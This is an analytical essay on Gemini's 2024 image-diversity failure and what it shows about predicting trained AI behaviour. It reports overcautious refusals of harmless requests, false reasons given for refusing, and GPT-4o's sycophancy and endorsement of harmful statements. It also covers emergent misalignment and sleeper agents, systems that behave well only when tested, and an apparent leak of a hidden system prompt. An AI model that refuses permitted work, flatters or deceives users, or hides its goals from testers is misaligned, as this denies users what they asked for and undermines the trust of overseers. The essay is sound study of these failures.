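According to the technical report on *Imagen 3*, Google looked for mismatches between a picture and the demographic terms in its prompt, whether the user stated those terms or implied them by naming a historically or culturally defined group. CNN's white farmers are an example of the first case, and the popes are an example of the second. Google concluded that the model "matched user expected behavior". Its red-teamers also searched for "historical inaccuracies", which Google had not mentioned as a target when it launched the feature in February.

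These were the right things to test, but the report does not give examples, the number of historical prompts or a failure rate. The tests also covered only the image model, Imagen 3. The February fault had probably arisen in the text that reached Imagen 2, so these tests would not have caught a repeat of it. Google wrote that it evaluates each application separately, but it did not publish those results.

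The report also discusses refusals in principle but gives no refusal rate. Google acknowledged that a model could comply with every safety policy by refusing all requests, but would then be useless. It therefore developed Imagen 3 to follow the user's request as closely as possible and relied on measures outside the model for much of the safety work.

The demographic results are the most informative. The first four rows of this table come from the test with 140 professions, and the last two come from a separate set of general prompts for pictures of people.

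| Measure | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures in the three lightest skin tones | 71% | 59% |
| Pictures in skin tones 7 and 8 | 5% | 13% |
| Pictures in the two darkest skin tones | 0% | 0.3% |
| Faces that looked female | 30% | 36% |
| Prompts that produced only one apparent sex | 50% | 15% |
| Prompts that produced only one band of skin tones | 26% | 20% |

Google had made the image model's default output somewhat more varied, so any correction added to the prompt needed to change less. The biggest improvement was that more prompts produced both sexes. The darkest skin tones remained almost absent.

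An independent test supports the impression of a more cautious approach. Friedrich and colleagues faulted Imagen 3, among other models, for too little variety rather than too much. They also mistakenly blame Imagen 3 for the pictures of February 2024, when Gemini was using Imagen 2.

### A Gemini model that draws

Imagen 3 was still a separate image model that worked from a written description. In 2025 Google turned to native image generation, in which a Gemini model produces the picture itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash could already do this, but its image quality was limited. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, became much better known under its nickname, Nano Banana. Mint's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image does it all* describes its August 2025 launch.

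Google released a new version, Nano Banana Pro, in November 2025, according to Raisinghani's *Nano Banana 2*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* states that this version is built on Gemini 3 Pro. Nano Banana 2 followed in February 2026 and uses Gemini 3 Flash. In October 2026, Google released Nano Banana 2.1, built on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and scheduled the previous generation for withdrawal on 29 October, according to the Turkish newspaper Sabah's *Google, görsel üretimde yeni bir çerçeve sunan "Nano Banana 2.1" modelini duyurdu* (2026).

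A language model writes by producing tokens, or small pieces of text, one at a time, each depending on everything before it. In *Nano Banana can be prompt engineered for extremely nuanced AI image generation*, Willison (2025) relays the finding that Nano Banana makes pictures the same way, using 1,290 tokens for each. Google's prices are consistent with that figure. Mint reports $30 per million tokens and about $0.039 per picture, which works out to about 1,300 tokens per picture.

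If the context is all the text the model has received, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the picture, then

P(picture | context) = P(t₁ | context) × P(t₂ | context, t₁) × … × P(t₁₂₉₀ | context, t₁, …, t₁₂₈₉)

The context can include the hidden instruction, the user's exact words and the earlier conversation, whereas Imagen 2 received only the rewritten description.

A developer who wants more variety can therefore now give the instruction directly to the model that generates the image. That model can interpret "show a range of people" in light of "a German soldier in 1943", and it was trained on text about the German army as well as pictures. This should make it easier to apply an instruction only where it fits, but it doesn't guarantee it, because Gemini's language model had made the error about the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor in text, without using an image model.

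Google could also train the model to draw more varied people, but this would now change weights that the model also uses for text. Google can still use the older methods of rewriting prompts before they reach a native model and filtering the model's inputs and outputs.

Native generation also makes it easier for a model to look up facts before drawing, the remedy that Wan and colleagues had tested on DALL·E 3. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for Nano Banana 2, includes results for a version that searches for text and pictures. In human comparisons of factual accuracy in infographics, Nano Banana 2 scored 1,074 without search and 1,114 with it, while the first Nano Banana scored 881. On the usual scale for such scores, raters would prefer Nano Banana 2 without search to the original about three times in four, and the version with search to the one without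 it about 56 per cent of the time. However, infographics are very different from pictures of historical people, for which the card has no similar test.

### The hidden instructions seen in November 2025

Willison's post includes a picture that appears to show part of Nano Banana's hidden instructions. A user had asked the model to draw the "General Principles" from its previous text as refrigerator magnets. Many of the words are garbled, but several rules are legible, including ones that call for a detailed caption covering all the visual elements, make a photograph the default style, and ban buzzwords such as "breathtaking" and "Unreal Engine". A rule about translation contains the words "The rewrite MUST".

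These are instructions for writing a description, so Google was probably still rewriting at least some prompts in November 2025, even though the model could generate images directly from the user's words, and the design had changed less than the term "native" suggests.

None of the legible rules mentions race or sex. That is weak evidence that Google had dropped its diversity instruction, because the magnets show only one section of the text, and the line about how to describe people is garbled. Google could also have put such a rule in another section or trained the behaviour into the model.

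The picture is also weaker evidence of a hidden instruction than the lettering on Gemini's medieval king, because Nano Banana is built on a language model and could have invented the text before drawing it. The list of banned words is odd enough that the model seems unlikely to have invented all of it, but Willison writes only that the prompt "appears" to have leaked the text.

### Who the current models draw

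Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four neutral prompts: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". He generated 400 pictures per prompt with each model, 3,200 in all, and used a face-analysis program to estimate sex, race and age.

| Result | Nano Banana | GPT Image 1.5 |
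|---|---|---|
| Classified as women | 93.7% | 29.4% |
| Classified as white | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Classified as Black | 0% | 2.4% |
| Classified as Asian | 0% | 0.4% |
| Average apparent age | 26.5 | 31.7 |

Nano Banana drew no one whom the program classified as Black or Asian in 1,600 attempts. If one picture in 500 had shown a Black person by this measure, the chance of seeing none in 1,600 would be only about 4 per cent. A correction like the one in February 2024 would have been obvious in this sample.

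The two models had opposite biases on sex, and small changes in wording could greatly change the results. GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 99 per cent of its pictures of "a human being" but women in 73 per cent of its pictures of "someone". Nano Banana drew mostly women for all four prompts.

The figures for race are less certain than those for sex. Balestri also measured skin tone on the ten-step Monk scale. Nano Banana's averages for the four prompts ranged from about 4.2 to 5.1, darker than GPT Image 1.5's average of around 3.5, which is odd if nearly all the people were white. Balestri suggests that blush and warm make-up on the many women darkened the measurements, but the program may also have classified some people of other races as white. He used Google's developer interface, so the Gemini app could behave differently if Google adds instructions there.

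Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, compared generated pictures with US census data. They tested Imagen 4 Fast, a cheaper version of Google's later Imagen model, along with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. Each of their 150 prompts named an occupation, a place or a surname. The surname prompts used the words "A person with the last name" followed by the name. They made 15,000 pictures with each model, 100 for each prompt.

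The idea comes from US anti-discrimination law, where courts have accepted that treatment based on a surname or a neighbourhood can reveal racial bias. The census records the racial make-up of people with a given surname, so the researchers could compare each set of pictures with a specific population without having to decide what a fair mix would be.

Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people more than the other two models and drew lighter, more uniform skin tones. For surnames and places, its pictures also differed most from the census in their share of Black people. Stable Diffusion had the most varied skin tones but was furthest from the census overall, so varied pictures can still match the population poorly.

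These results are limited because Mucher and colleagues mainly wanted to test their method, and chose fast, cheap models partly to save money. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash assign a single race to each face, so a Google model's judgement affects all the results. But both studies found too many white people even though Imagen 4 and Nano Banana work differently, so changing how the model generates images has evidently not removed the bias.

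*Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) tested Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 on scenes from software companies. Both models usually gave a team a mixture of skin tones, but their pictures were less varied when they drew one person at a time. Imagen 4 still drew more men than women in groups, though the imbalance was much smaller than in its pictures of individuals. Baum and Villasenor had seen something similar in DALL·E 3, where adding "a group of" to a prompt produced more variety.

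The study included no historical scenes, so it is unclear whether Imagen 4 also mixes skin tones in groups where that would be historically inaccurate.

### Historical accuracy and refusals

No published study seems to have measured how often Google's current models give historical figures the wrong race or sex. The test by Friedrich and colleagues comes closest, since it covers popes, samurai and Roman legionaries, but the newest Google model it includes is Imagen 3. *Synthetic History* covers many periods and activities, but it uses its demographic estimates only to spot extreme errors.

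In its model card for Nano Banana 2, Google DeepMind advertises "historically accurate scenes" but lists factuality among the model's remaining weaknesses. The card includes no demographic results. Elsewhere, Google DeepMind mentions red-teaming and evaluations for "representation" but gives no figures. Google published less about demographic representation for Nano Banana 2 than it had for Imagen 3 in 2024, when the failure was recent.

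The lack of obvious scandals is some evidence that these models have improved. Millions of people have used them, many of those people know about Gemini's images of Black popes, and similar images would spread quickly. But an error has to be striking, and its subject famous, to cause a scandal. A few implausible faces in a crowd of medieval farmers would probably go unnoticed.

Google now tracks needless refusals by its language models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* includes a test of "unjustified refusals", which measures whether the model can answer borderline requests while remaining safe. *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, also from Google DeepMind, reports that such refusals remain low. Nano Banana 2 and 2.1 are built on these models, but the results do not apply to pictures, which can go through extra filters. Dai and colleagues got no picture from Nano Banana 2 for about a fifth of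 their harmless but stereotype-prone requests.

Users have also complained about refusals that have nothing to do with race. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user says a safety filter blocked a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. Another reports trouble with ordinary fashion terms such as "bikini" and "swimwear". People whose requests succeed rarely start such threads, so the complaints do not show how common the problem is.

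### The executive order on "woke AI"

The February pictures eventually became an argument for federal policy. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, one of three orders on AI that accompanied his AI Action Plan, according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14319*. The Federal Register published the official text as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025).

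The order's first example is a "major AI model" that drew popes, American founders and Vikings with the wrong race or sex, which it says was because the model was "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". The order does not name Google or Gemini, but it clearly describes Gemini's 2024 failure.

That explanation goes further than the evidence. Google did intend to vary the people in its pictures, and accuracy suffered. But the variety probably began with a written instruction, and nobody outside Google knows whether the company also trained a model to produce it. There is also no good evidence that Google knowingly accepted historically inaccurate pictures for the sake of diversity.

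The second example is "another AI model" that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. This closely resembles what Fox News Digital reported about Gemini in February 2024, so the order's first two examples may be about the same product.

The order applies to what the government buys. It even cautions against regulating how AI models work in the private marketplace, so it did not require Google to change the public Gemini app. Federal agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles:

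- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to "historical accuracy", and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** developers must not intentionally build "partisan or ideological judgments" into its output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The Gemini of February 2024 would have had trouble with both, because its pictures of senators were inaccurate and its diversity measure was deliberate and hidden from users. The order's definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which would have made it harder for Google to argue that variety in pictures of someone walking a dog is not an ideological judgement.

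The order defines a large language model as one that can generate natural-language responses to prompts. In the old design, the rule would have covered the language model that rewrote the request but not Imagen 2, which drew the picture and could not generate such responses. Nano Banana 2 produces both text and pictures, so it seems to fall within the definition. By changing the design, Google may have brought its image generation under a rule written for chatbots.

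The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending and had 120 days, until 20 November 2025, to issue guidance. The guidance had to allow for technical limits, make exceptions for national security systems, and help agencies decide whether to apply the principles to other kinds of AI model. Agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures for checking compliance. New contracts had to include the principles, and a company that broke them and failed to fix the problem would have to pay for removing its model.

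Companies could meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The guidance was to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. If Gemini's instruction about ethnicity was attached to each request, publishing the system prompt would have revealed it. If Google had instead trained the behavior into a separate prompt rewriter, the system prompt could have shown no sign of it, and only test results would have exposed the problem.

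The order also gives companies a reason not to correct the bias Balestri measured. A company that did so would be deliberately changing how its model represents race, and might have to defend that to a federal customer. If it left the model drawing white people 96 per cent of the time, it could say that the result was unintended.

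## Whether the episode is evidence about trained dispositions

A trained disposition is a behavioral tendency that training has put into a model's weights. Some commentators took Gemini's failure as a sign that developers do not know what their methods will make an AI system do. This is a much bigger claim than saying Google launched a bad product, and the case supports only part of it.

### The argument from the episode

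The argument has five steps:

1. Google wanted Gemini to vary the people in its pictures when a request left them open, and otherwise to draw what the user asked for.
2. Google adjusted the system to get that behaviour.
3. The system instead varied the people in historical scenes where this was false, and refused harmless requests.
4. Google released it without noticing the difference, or without stopping it.
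5. Therefore, developers cannot reliably predict what their adjustments will make an AI system do.

Raghavan conceded most of the first three steps when he described the tuning and wrote that "This wasn't what we intended".

Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, made a popular version of the argument in a thread on X. Benzinga's *Google's Gemini Debacle Is Bigger Than 'Woke' Squabbles, Former Reddit CEO Says* quotes his claim that the issue "is not really about woke/DEI" but about a much bigger problem. Wong compared Gemini to the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which must obey the Three Laws of Robotics. The robots do something frightening and people panic, but the robots turn out to have been following their laws. In the later novels they arrive at a "Zeroth Law" and conclude that they should irradiate the Earth so that people leave to colonise the galaxy. Wong thought it more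 worrying if the false pictures were an accident than if they were a political choice, because a company can reverse a choice, whereas an accident would mean that it did not control its product.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that Google had released a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, while it was obviously misaligned. He said its safety training had not produced what the people who ordered it wanted, and that this showed up on ordinary requests rather than elaborate tricks. He acknowledged that some staff might have got what they wanted, but doubted they had wanted it to go so far. Even if they had, he thought it would still be a failure, because being able to steer a model doesn't help if the people steering it choose badly.

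The former employees in Block and Reingold's article reject step 1, since they think the result reflected what Google valued, which would mean there was no gap between what Google wanted and what it got. Good Tech Things' *The end is gemi nigh*, by a writer who had left Google the month before, counters that if Google had plotted to rewrite history, it would be hard to explain why it admitted the fault and disabled the feature at once. This argument is weak by itself, because a company that liked the pictures might still drop them after an outcry. But the same writer describes former colleagues as living in "deathly fear of screwing up a good thing", which fits a misjudged precaution better than a plot.

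### If Gemini only followed an instruction

Ben Thompson's newsletter Stratechery reproduces a post by the statistician Nate Silver that begins, "Gemini is behaving exactly as instructed." If a hidden instruction told Gemini to add ethnicities to every picture of people, the images of German soldiers are evidence that Google wrote a bad instruction, not that training gives models dispositions nobody expects. This objection is serious because there is strong evidence that something added racial terms to the text.

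One could reply that step 5 covers adjustments in general, and an instruction is an adjustment. Asimov's robots obey their instructions too, so Wong's version still holds. But read this way, it makes no claim about training in particular.

A better reply is that the way a model follows instructions is itself a trained disposition. A language model that receives "show a range of people" together with "a German soldier in 1943" has to combine the two somehow. A human illustrator with the same brief would probably have left the German army alone, or asked. Gemini's language model had almost certainly learned enough history to do likewise, so its failure to apply that history may reflect its training. How far it does depends on what Google wrote, which outsiders do not know. These are the main possibilities:

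| How the racial terms got into the text | Did the model generalise badly? | Could a careful reader of Google's text have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to vary everyone, with no exceptions | No | Yes |
| An instruction with an exception for history, which the model misapplied | Yes | Probably not |
| A rewriter that learned from present-day examples and carried the habit over to history | Yes | Perhaps |
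| A rewriter that learned from examples with varied historical figures | No | Yes |

The argument about dispositions depends on either a misapplied exception or a habit that spread beyond its training examples. Raghavan's explanation, that the tuning "failed to account for" cases that should not show a range, most naturally describes a missing exception. That fits the plain instruction well and a misapplied exception poorly. It also fits a rewriter trained without historical examples, so the pictures could still be evidence about training, but they are not clear evidence of it.

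This also affects Mowshowitz's claim. If the fault was in an instruction, Google released a misaligned product, and the model inside it may have been working normally.

### If anyone could have predicted the pictures

Silver also calls a request for different groups of people, such as Vikings or ice-hockey players, "the base case, not an edge case", and describes the behaviour as "incredibly predictable". The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini Anti-Whiteness Disaster Is a Cautionary Tale About... Gaming?* argues that no company can test every prompt users will think of, and that methods for steering AI systems fail "at the edges". Silver is more convincing here because, although nobody can test every prompt, a request for a pope is far from an edge case.

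The usual reply is that an obvious result still counts as unpredicted if the people in charge did not predict it. Mowshowitz argues that a safety method has to work as companies really apply it, in a rush and with stupid mistakes, so any plan that assumes large companies will avoid such mistakes is doomed. That seems right, but it supports the conclusion that these developers did not predict the result, not step 5's conclusion that developers cannot. The remedy for their failure is to give someone a list of historical prompts to test and the authority to delay a launch, whereas an inability to predict would require research into how training works.

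The refusals were harder to predict from an instruction about variety than the better-known pictures were, so they are better evidence for step 5. But their cause is unknown, and if Google had added a clumsy second instruction about race, somebody might have foreseen the refusals as easily as the pictures.

### A fault that everyone could see

Gemini's fault was obvious, and Google stopped it from generating pictures of people within two days. Many people who worry about AI are more concerned about a capable system with a concealed goal, which would not reveal itself through such obvious errors and might be hard to switch off. Mowshowitz himself called Gemini's failure the best kind of disaster, because it physically hurt nobody and everyone could learn from it.

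But the fault was visible mainly because the subjects were famous. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system can find the best allocation, but a bias about sex or age distorts its choices. Each assignment might look reasonable by itself, so the bias would show only in the whole record. Google released a model that produced false pictures of popes, so it might well release one with a bias that is harder to notice.

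Google's failure to catch such an obvious fault is poor evidence that it would also miss a hidden goal, though that may be true. Google probably missed the fault because nobody looked in the right place. A hidden goal is dangerous because even looking in the right place may not reveal it, since the system could behave well whenever somebody tests it. The Gemini episode shows how badly one company searched before one launch, but it is very weak evidence about how well a thorough search would work.

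### One case and no rate

We know about Gemini's pictures because they went wrong. People rarely write about adjustments that work as planned, so the famous cases are a misleading sample of the effects of tuning.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that careful developers have a public failure like this in one launch out of 1,000, and careless ones in one out of 20. If somebody picked a single launch at random and it failed, that failure would be 50 times likelier under the careless rate. But people watch many launches and remember the worst. This table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure:

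| Launches watched | If developers are careful | If developers are careless | How many times likelier if careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% | 50 |
| 200 | 18% | almost 100% | 5.5 |
| 2,000 | 86% | almost 100% | 1.2 |

With 2,000 launches, one scandal is almost no evidence about which rate is right.

Defenders can point to the word "reliably" in step 5 and reply that in some fields one failure is enough to reject a method. If a mistake could be catastrophic, a process that allowed this failure is not good enough, however well it performs on average. That reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend on the stakes, which were low for an image generator.

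Similar errors at Meta and Adobe, and OpenAI's admission that early versions of DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting overcorrected, are weaker evidence than they seem. At least some of these companies were trying to correct the same bias in similar ways, so their errors look more like one recurring fault than several independent failures. To estimate how often tuning has unforeseen side effects, someone would have to make many adjustments deliberately and record every result, including the unremarkable ones.

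### Instruction, training or motive

People have cited the episode as an example of a badly specified instruction, of training that generalises too widely, and of a motive the system conceals. The evidence is much stronger for some of these explanations than for others, and each would need a different remedy.

The pictures best fit the case of a badly specified instruction, in which the system follows the text but the text leaves something out. The developer can fix this by rewriting the text. The Algorithmic Bridge essay calls the pictures specification gaming, a term it takes from Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without achieving what its author wanted. Her definition covers the pictures, but "gaming" suggests that the system found a clever loophole, and Gemini needed no cleverness to add an ethnicity to a king. The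 essay itself describes a badly specified instruction when it says that Google did not consider that Gemini would "obediently apply" its instructions to medieval kings.

Training generalises too widely when a model learns something from one set of cases and extends it to others that only look similar. Rewriting an instruction may not fix this, and the developer may have to retrain the model on better examples. Gemini's refusals are probably an example, because refusal training has made other models refuse harmless requests in the same way, though stricter instructions or an extra filter could have caused some of them. Friedrich and colleagues think Google's efforts to recalibrate the system led to the excessive filtering. That may explain some of it, but some refusals came before Google had publicly responded.

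Thompson also blames the pictures on training, specifically "over-aggressive RLHF". RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. He does not show that it caused the pictures, and an added instruction explains them more simply. Training is a better explanation for some of the written answers he lists, such as Gemini's refusals to help promote meat or sell a goldfish, because an instruction about the people in pictures can hardly have caused those.

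These written answers also encouraged people to talk about the system's own views. The New York Times' *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024), an opinion column, describes Gemini's behaviour as "a weird emanation of the A.I.'s underlying worldview". In its examples, Gemini lectured users who wanted a Norman Rockwell image about "harmful stereotypes" and refused on ethical grounds to give a recipe for foie gras, but treated cannibalism as morally ambiguous. Silver compared Gemini's politics to those of the median member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors.

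A similar slant on so many subjects is some evidence of a general trained disposition, though users were looking for embarrassing answers and posted the most embarrassing ones they found. "Worldview" is a reasonable name for such a pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that the model had a motive. If the people who rated Gemini's answers or wrote its training examples had certain opinions in common, the model would pick up the slant without any motive.

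A claim that Gemini had a concealed motive would need evidence of behaviour that the simpler causes do not predict, such as switching to another method when someone blocked the first, or behaving well only when it seemed to be under observation. No account of the episode describes anything like this. Gemini produced false pictures for reporters as well as for ordinary users, and its replies sometimes described the pictures as "diverse".

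Users could not see the terms that the system added to their requests, though, and Gemini gave false reasons for refusing. Mowshowitz argued that Google was in effect teaching its model to deceive, and compared Gemini to a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave differently when it meets a certain trigger. But Google, not Gemini, hid the instruction from users. Gemini could also have given false reasons without a motive, since language models often make up explanations. Mowshowitz's argument would be stronger if Google had rewarded Gemini for such explanations, but there is no evidence that it did.

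### What Gemini could draw and what it drew

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it systematically tends to do). Gemini's inaccurate pictures were a failure of propensity, not capability, because Imagen 2 had produced plausible images of medieval English people when used outside Gemini.

Imagen 2 would very probably have passed a test of ability, which would have given it a full description, such as "a white man in the uniform of a German soldier", and checked that the picture matched. A test of behaviour would have given the complete app a prompt that a user might type, such as "a German soldier in 1943", and checked the pictures it returned. A more capable image model would not have prevented the failure, and might have drawn the ethnicities added to the prompt more faithfully.

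The two kinds of test also need different scoring. More ability is never a disadvantage, but a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task an ideal band, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If θ is the strength of the system's tendency, then

P(success) = A × σ(a × (θ − l)) × σ(a × (u − θ))

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The number a sets how sharply the chance of success falls near the band's limits, and A makes that chance exactly 1 in the middle of the band. In one of their examples, a system that prefers red things has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference causes that mistake, so the band is wider.

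The same formula can describe Gemini. Let θ be its tendency to vary the people in a picture, on a scale from −3 to 3. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the band for a request for a doctor runs from 0 to 2 and the band for a request for a German soldier runs from −3 to −1. With the basic steepness set to 1, the paper's adjustment for band width gives a = 2.72 and A = 1.14.

| Tendency to vary people (θ) | Success on "a doctor" | Success on "a German soldier in 1943" |
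|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.5% |
| −0.5 | 23% | 23% |
| −2 | 0.5% | 100% |

No fixed tendency is right for both requests, and a compromise fails about three-quarters of the time on each. Google needed a system whose tendency depended on the subject, so reducing variety overall would not have solved the problem. A test that measured only the overall level of variety would not have shown whether the system adjusted to the subject.

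Propensity tests can work in simple cases. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push six families of language models towards one extreme or the other on four tendencies, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one does not know about. Their estimates of these tendencies from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and combining tendencies with capabilities predicted it better than using either alone. This suggests that behaviour on one set of tasks can be informative about behaviour on another, which is encouraging for anyone trying to verify an AI system's dispositions.

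However, they had created these tendencies themselves and knew which ones to measure. Their method also measures a model together with its prompt. That is the right thing to measure before a launch, because users interact with the whole product, but the method would not have shown whether Gemini's tendency came from its weights or its instructions.

Work on such tests is still at an early stage, and Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* that research in this area is limited. In October 2026 they released scales and test questions for 28 propensities. One language model wrote 8,376 questions, and another judged which levels of the propensity each question called for. The judgement matched the intended range exactly for 30.5 per cent of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2 per cent. This tested the questions and did not measure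 the propensities of any AI system.

The 28 propensities include neuroticism, altruism and the need for power, but not a tendency to change the race or sex of people in pictures. A developer who ran all of these tests on Gemini could still have missed the fault. DivBench does test for it, because Friedrich and colleagues built it after the episode, when the fault was already widely known.

The episode gives developers good reason to test the complete product on many kinds of subject, with a separate standard for what each request should produce. Gemini made its errors openly, so the episode gives no reason to think such a test would have missed them. But a system that recognised tests and behaved well only during them would pass, and the events of February 2024 do not help developers detect such a system.

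## How well side effects of tuning can be predicted

Outsiders do not know whether training caused Gemini's inaccurate pictures, so evidence about training has to come from cases where a developer is known to have changed a model's weights. The best-documented product failure of this kind is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Researchers have also deliberately produced thousands of smaller examples, and some have tried to predict the side effects from the training data.

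### The flattering version of GPT-4o

The update made GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it endorsing harmful statements.

OpenAI's first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company wanted a default personality that felt "more intuitive and effective" but relied too much on short-term feedback from users. The longer account, of 2 May, explains how this changed the model.

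OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data, and added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

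A made-up example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose training scores each answer as

score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user feedback

In a simplified example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main training signal and 0.6 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer leads by 0.2 − 0.5w, so the flattering answer scores higher once w passes 0.4. If w starts at 0.2 and three changes each add 0.08, any one of them raises w only to 0.28 and the honest answer still leads, but all three together raise it to 0.44 and the flattering answer leads. Real training shifts behaviour more gradually, and OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment.

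OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

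No launch test measured sycophancy either. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but their research on related problems was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI decided to launch because the metrics were good, even though a few testers were uneasy. Willison (2025) thought this decision was the biggest mistake.

The A/B test was also a poor check on this particular fault. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of feedback. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on those ratings.

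OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The edit shows that an instruction can soften a tendency that training produced, though OpenAI evidently did not think the edit was enough.

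### How the two reviews compare

| | Gemini's pictures of people | The GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer changed | Probably an instruction, possibly weights | Weights, partly through a new reward signal |
| Was the fault on the developer's published list of things to avoid? | No | Yes |
| Did tests look for it? | Unknown, but Brin blamed poor testing | No launch test measured it |
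| What did a user trial find? | No trial is public | Users liked the new version |
| Did anyone give a warning? | Yes, according to unnamed sources | Some testers felt uneasy, according to OpenAI |
| Time from release to withdrawal | Three weeks | Four days |

Google's published list of risks did not include historical inaccuracy. OpenAI's rules covered sycophancy, but its launch tests did not, so the written rule also needed a test whose result could stop a launch.

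Gemini's fault was also easier to see than GPT-4o's sycophancy. A single picture of a Black soldier in a 1943 German uniform is plainly wrong, but a single warm answer may be reasonable. Sycophancy is a tendency across many answers, so testers have to compare how often the old and new versions agree with mistaken users. A handful of prompts would probably have exposed Gemini's problem but not GPT-4o's.

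The GPT-4o case is much better evidence that training can give a model a disposition its developer did not want, but weaker evidence that nobody could have predicted it. OpenAI already knew about the risk, and a model rewarded for pleasing users would predictably do more to please them.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that was harder to foresee. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset about business skills and found after release that the data had made the model more dishonest. It left that part of the training out of the next version, Opus 4.8.

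### Narrow training with broad effects

In the most famous experiment on unexpected side effects, *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), researchers fine-tuned (further trained) language models on answers containing code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the openly available Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

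Two control conditions help to explain why. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so learning to program was not the cause. Models trained on insecure code did not become misaligned either when the prompts presented the code as educational. What the code implies about the assistant seems to matter more than the code itself. Someone who gives students flawed code for a lesson is being helpful, unlike someone who slips it to an unsuspecting user.

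Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports datasets. Each model answered 168 prompts from outside its training subject, with eight answers per prompt. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8 per cent of the time, the financial model 34.5 per cent and the sports model 27.3 per cent.

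Such rates should be compared with how often the model misbehaved before the training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) makes this adjustment and measures each type of misbehaviour separately. Gemma-4-31B already scored as misaligned on deception about 70 per cent of the time, so a high rate afterwards would be weak evidence that the training had caused it. Changing the thresholds for scoring answers barely affected which models came out worst.

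The effect can also depend on details that have nothing to do with morality, which a forecaster who looked only at the meaning of the training examples would miss. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment, and at first a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once. Much of this apparent recovery reflected a difference in the length of the answers in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly.

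One of the two main explanations of the effect is that fine-tuning brings out a character the model had already learned from its original training text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to look for features that pushed the model towards misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature.

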